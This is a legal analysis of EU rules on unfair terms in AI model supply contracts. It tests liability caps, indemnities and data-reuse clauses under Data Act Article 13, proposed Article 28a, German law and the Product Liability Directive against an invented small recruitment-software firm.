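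The compromise left this out. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reproduces the text Parliament adopted on 16 June. Article 25(2) still applies only to the original provider of an AI system, though the provider's duty is now more specific. Where relevant, it must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The provider can still avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

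The new wording instead covers general-purpose models in Article 25(4), by adding "AI model" to the list of things a third party may supply. This mostly confirms what the open-source exception already implied. It also means that the assistance a small firm gets from a model developer under Article 25 depends on the agreement it can negotiate, whereas Parliament's March version would have given it a direct claim to cooperation under the Act. The June text adds no unfairness test to Article 25 and does not change the AI Office's option to recommend model contract terms.

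The Portuguese law firm MLGTS noted that after the June vote, the Council still had to formally adopt the amendments, and they had to be published. The Council had already committed to approving them. The amendments also postpone the high-risk obligations, including those in Article 25, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

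## Testing the two rules on a foundation-model licence

The case for unfairness control in AI contracts rests on four premises:

1. Foundation-model providers dictate the terms of supply.
2. Those terms put losses on firms that are less able to prevent them.
3. Small firms cannot bargain for better terms.
4. Making the terms non-binding returns the losses to the provider.

D'Orazio's *The Contractual Governance of AI between the Public and Private Sectors* examines the standard business terms of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concludes that customers usually cannot negotiate them. A business that dislikes the terms can adapt to them or settle for a weaker product elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which works badly when users lack practical control.

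It is harder to say whether the losses fall on the wrong firm. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), in the law journal SCRIPTed, divides duties by four principles: who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who is capable of preventing it. In the earlier example of a model update that biased a hiring tool, control and capability point to the model provider, which trained the model and can repair it. Foreseeability points partly downstream, since Teichmann expects a company using AI in hiring to anticipate discrimination and check for it. Both sides benefit. The principles therefore suggest sharing the loss, with the model provider bearing the larger part.

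Teichmann also reports that American employers and banks press AI vendors for audits and indemnities, which suggests that some customers have leverage. But a bank can offer a vendor far more business than a 12-person firm can.

Neither D'Orazio nor Teichmann discusses Article 13 of the Data Act or Article 28a, so neither asks whether striking out a term would change who pays.

### An invented contract

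The contract and figures below are invented and extend the earlier recruitment example. The software firm has 12 staff and pays €30,000 a year for the foundation model behind its screening tool. The provider gives no warranty, caps its liability at one year's fees and may reuse the firm's data for its own purposes. The firm must indemnify the provider against third-party claims and reimburse any regulatory fine connected with its use of the model. Before signing in 2026, the firm asked for better terms on each of these clauses, and the provider refused.

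As before, a biased update leads an employer to settle with older applicants and recover €400,000 from the firm. This time the applicants also sue the provider, which spends €50,000 on the case, and a regulator fines the provider €100,000 under the AI Act. If every clause is enforceable, the firm bears the full €550,000 and the provider bears nothing.

The warranty disclaimer comes first, because a liability cap is irrelevant if the provider has broken no promise. Both EU rules blacklist terms whose effect is to exclude liability for breach. The provider would answer that "as is" merely describes what it sold. That answer might succeed under Article 13, since courts cannot review the contract's main subject matter. Article 28a has no such exemption, and its imbalance test gives the firm a second argument.

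The cap falls under both black lists because it also limits liability for gross negligence. The provider might be grossly negligent if it released the update without its usual bias tests, but its negligence would probably be ordinary if it ran them properly and missed an effect that appears only in CVs. If a court must strike out the whole term, as the Bundesnetzagentur maintains, the provider cannot rely on the cap in either case. If the cap had not applied to gross negligence, the result for ordinary negligence would depend on whether a court found the limit inappropriate (Article 13) or the imbalance significant (Article 28a). The imbalance looks significant, because the provider's liability stops at €30,000 while the firm's indemnity has no limit.

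The indemnity is blacklisted to the extent that it makes the firm pay for the provider's gross negligence. Article 13 may still not apply, because the firm owes the money whether or not anyone has breached a data obligation. Article 28a is not limited to data obligations, and its ban on shifting penalties covers the fine.

The table shows how much of each loss the firm would bear, assuming that the disclaimer fails and the firm proves breach and loss. The Article 13 column also assumes a breach of a data-related obligation.

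| Loss | Neither rule | Article 13 | Article 28a |
|---|---|---|---|
| €400,000 settlement, original cap, ordinary or gross negligence | €370,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Same settlement, cap exempts gross negligence, provider ordinarily negligent | €370,000 | €0 or €370,000 | Probably €0 |
| Same settlement, cap exempts gross negligence, provider grossly negligent | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Provider's €50,000 litigation costs | €50,000 | €0 or €50,000 | Probably €0 |
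| Provider's €100,000 fine | €100,000, unless national law forbids it | Probably the same | €0 |

Article 13 works best against the clause on reusing data. Its grey-list item on harmful use, as published on EUR-Lex, specifically mentions commercially sensitive data and trade secrets. If the provider trained a competing recruitment product on the firm's scoring criteria, it would struggle to rebut the presumption. Article 28a has no equivalent item, but its test of commercial interest in "the information in question" would probably lead to the same result. Under either rule the provider loses its contractual permission to reuse the data, but that does not remove the data from a model it has already trained.

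### Clicking "accept"

If the firm had simply accepted the terms online, it would probably have lost its protection under both rules. It could argue that a website with no way to negotiate is the take-it-or-leave-it situation the Data Act describes, but clicking to accept closely fits recital 59's exclusion of terms that the customer merely accepts.

A written request for changes should name each clause the firm objects to, because under both rules it matters whether the firm tried to influence that particular term. If the provider later issues new terms, objecting again would be safest.

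More seriously, a small concession may defeat the protection. William Fry's *Data Act Deep Dive Part 4*, a law firm's guide, warns SMEs that they will generally lose their protection if they negotiate a term. Suppose the provider raises its cap from €30,000 to €45,000 and the customer agrees. The provider could then argue that the parties negotiated the cap, so it is not liable for the remaining €355,000. A court could reply that a token increase gives the customer no real influence, but recital 59 excludes terms agreed "in an amended form" and sets no minimum for the change.

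### Whether a faulty output breaches a data obligation

Law firms disagree about the scope of Article 13. Hogan Lovells, in *EU Data Act: Unfair contractual terms*, links it to data from connected products, such as cars and smartwatches, and related services. Mondaq's *The EU Data Act Has Taken Effect* applies it whenever a business contract contemplates data access and use. The broader reading is right, since the Act's unfair-terms chapter covers any private-sector data that businesses access and use under a contract.

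Even so, a court would probably not treat the biased scores alone as a breach of a data-related obligation. An applicant's score meets the Act's definition of data, since it is digital information that the firm pays to receive, but the firm is mainly buying a service that analyses CVs. If every digital output counted, Article 13 would govern almost any software contract, which is hard to reconcile with recital 60's focus on making data available. Parliament also proposed Article 28a while negotiating the Data Act, which suggests that it did not expect Article 13 to cover AI supply generally. On that view, the firm would have only the first column of the table.

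The firm has a better argument if the provider corrupted training data that the firm had uploaded, or withheld information about the model. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to tell downstream providers about a model's capabilities and limitations. D'Orazio argues that when the Act expressly requires one company to inform another, that duty becomes part of their contract. D'Orazio makes this argument about sellers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. If it also applied further upstream, the model provider would owe the firm information in digital form, and failing to supply it could breach a data-related obligation. The firm would still have to prove that the missing information would have prevented the loss.

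### When a cap excludes a remedy

Even if the provider exempts gross negligence from the cap, the firm could argue that it would recover so little, €30,000 of a €400,000 loss, that the cap in effect excludes its remedy. If that were right, the black list would apply and the provider could not defend the cap.

The argument that a low cap amounts to an exclusion of remedies is weak for a cap of this size. Both rules blacklist the exclusion of remedies, but the Data Act deals separately with inappropriate limits. That separate category would have little purpose if every low cap counted as an exclusion. A €50 cap might count as one, because nobody would sue for €50. A clause that excludes compensation for third-party settlements might too, if those settlements are the main loss a hiring tool is likely to cause.

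### Choosing non-EU law

The EU's Rome I Regulation generally lets businesses choose which country's law governs their contract. But if all the other elements of the contract are located in the EU, choosing Californian law does not displace EU rules that the parties cannot exclude, such as Article 13. This might protect a Belgian firm that contracts with a provider's Irish subsidiary, but it would not protect a firm that contracts directly with the American parent.

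That firm would have to argue that Article 13 is an overriding mandatory provision, meaning a rule so important to the public interest that a court applies it whatever law the parties chose. In *Ingmar* (2000), the Court of Justice held that a Californian company could not use Californian law to avoid paying the compensation EU law guarantees to commercial agents. Article 13 also protects a weaker business, so the comparison is reasonable, but the Data Act does not settle the point. The argument would have been harder to make for Article 28a, which did not even forbid the parties to exclude it.

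An arbitration clause may be a bigger obstacle. Arbitrators in San Francisco would probably start from the law named in the contract, and if they rejected a small firm's claim, the firm would have little chance of reviving it in its home courts.

### What replaces a void term

Removing the cap does not guarantee the firm €400,000, because national contract law then applies and may limit the damages. In Ireland the firm could generally recover only losses that arose naturally from the breach or that both parties had in mind when they signed. If the model provider knew that the firm was building a hiring tool, a discrimination claim was a fairly obvious risk.

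If the firm installed the update without testing it, and national law allows a reduction for contributory fault, a court might also hold the firm 25% responsible and award it €300,000. National law can thus divide losses as Teichmann's principles suggest, whereas the unfairness rules determine only whether a term is binding.

### Three objections

Economists would expect providers to charge more if they bore more of the losses. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers like this firm and one of them suffers the €400,000 loss each year. Removing the cap costs the provider another €370,000 a year, or €370 per customer, about 1% of the fee. If 20 customers suffer the loss each year, the extra cost is €7,400 per customer, about a quarter of the fee. A large provider can usually spread such losses more easily than a firm with 12 staff.

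However, faults in a shared model may not be independent. One bad update could affect all 1,000 customers at once and expose the provider to another €370 million. The provider might therefore refuse to supply high-risk uses, leaving small firms with fewer models to choose from. This is a good reason to allow reasonable caps on liability for ordinary negligence, but not to protect a provider that skipped its tests, since testing the update once would have protected every customer.

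Small firms are likely to avoid suing a supplier they depend on when the loss is €5,000. But a €400,000 loss could bankrupt the firm, and its insurer or liquidator may have no reason to preserve the relationship. Unfairness control can also help a firm that does not sue, because the firm can refuse to pay under an unfair indemnity and leave the provider to decide whether to go to court. In ordinary disputes, however, firms will often leave unfair terms unchallenged, and neither rule does much to change that.

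Providers can also argue that the downstream firm best understands how it uses the model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, accept that a model provider should generally not be responsible for risks that arise only from a customer's use, unless, for example, it failed to warn about known limitations. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) agrees that users best understand their own use, but points out that they may know nothing about the model's limitations.

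The provider's liability should depend on what caused the fault. If the firm had fine-tuned the model on biased hiring records, striking out the cap would not make the provider liable, because it would have breached nothing. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the base model so that testers can check whether a problem predates the customer's changes. In the invented case, comparing the model before and after the update would probably show where the bias came from, but only if the provider still has the old version and gives the firm access to it.

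### Duties on the upstream provider

The law can regulate model providers directly instead of controlling contracts. Parliament's 2023 text would have required every foundation-model provider to examine its data sources for bias, mitigate any bias it found, and keep technical documentation for ten years (EUR-Lex). The final Act mainly requires documentation and transparency, and only providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must assess and mitigate risk.

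Such duties protect customers who never tried to negotiate. They also help where the firm has no contract with the company that caused the fault. Unfairness control generally helps only against the firm's direct contractual partner, which may be a cloud platform reselling someone else's model. *Rules for High Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the provider of a high-risk system may be unable even to identify every upstream supplier.

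But a fine goes to the public budget and does not compensate the firm for its €400,000 loss. Teichmann looks to civil liability to fill this gap, partly through the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025. That directive would in any case have dealt with non-contractual claims.

Teichmann also wants the AI Office to recommend clauses that require model providers to share technical information, report newly discovered risks and help to fix them. These clauses would make a breach easier to prove, but the proposal does not mention liability caps. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), dated November, reports that the voluntary model terms under Article 25(4) had still not appeared. It describes the EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI as an emerging framework, though private suppliers need not use them.

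### German control of business terms

If German law governs the contract, it would help the firm more than either EU rule. The German Civil Code lets courts review standard terms (terms drafted for repeated use) even in contracts between businesses. The customer does not have to ask for changes first. To avoid review, the supplier must show that it seriously opened the clause to negotiation, so a polite refusal or a token concession would not be enough.

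A standard term is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party contrary to good faith, taking commercial custom into account. German courts generally reject exclusions of liability for gross negligence. They also restrict caps for ordinary negligence when the supplier breaches an essential duty, meaning one the customer must be able to rely on for the contract to achieve its purpose. The cap must then cover the foreseeable loss typical of such a contract. A €30,000 cap would probably fail if discrimination settlements are a typical risk of the licensed use. The statutory rules on damages would then apply, and the firm could claim the €400,000, less any reduction for its own fault. The indemnity would also be vulnerable, because German law normally makes damages depend on fault.

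Qualifying trade associations can also seek injunctions against void terms, which partly answers the worry that small firms are reluctant to sue. But suppliers can often avoid German law. A German firm that accepts Irish law in a contract with an Irish provider will usually lose this protection, whereas Article 13 applies in both countries. German companies have long complained that the courts are too strict, and some choose Swiss law for their contracts.

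### The new Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. It also covers the makers of defective components and software (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). A developer can therefore be liable for a defective foundation model built into another product. According to Hacker and Holweg, a firm that substantially modifies a model can itself become a manufacturer.

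The directive would not help with the invented settlement. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property or data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not qualify for compensation.

Suppose instead that the same firm sells a fitness app, and a defect in the model injures a user, causing €400,000 in damage. The user can claim the full amount from either the firm or the model provider, and no contract can limit that right. If the firm pays, it can seek reimbursement from the provider under national law. The directive does not generally prevent large suppliers from capping that reimbursement claim, so a valid €30,000 cap would leave the firm to bear €370,000 of the loss. If the user sues the provider instead, the provider could try to recover the whole €400,000 through the firm's indemnity.

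The directive expressly addresses contracts between manufacturers in one provision. It allows the manufacturer of a finished product to agree not to seek reimbursement from a micro or small enterprise that supplies software as a component. The 12-person firm could use this provision when selling software to a carmaker, but the provision does not protect the firm when it buys a model from a large developer.
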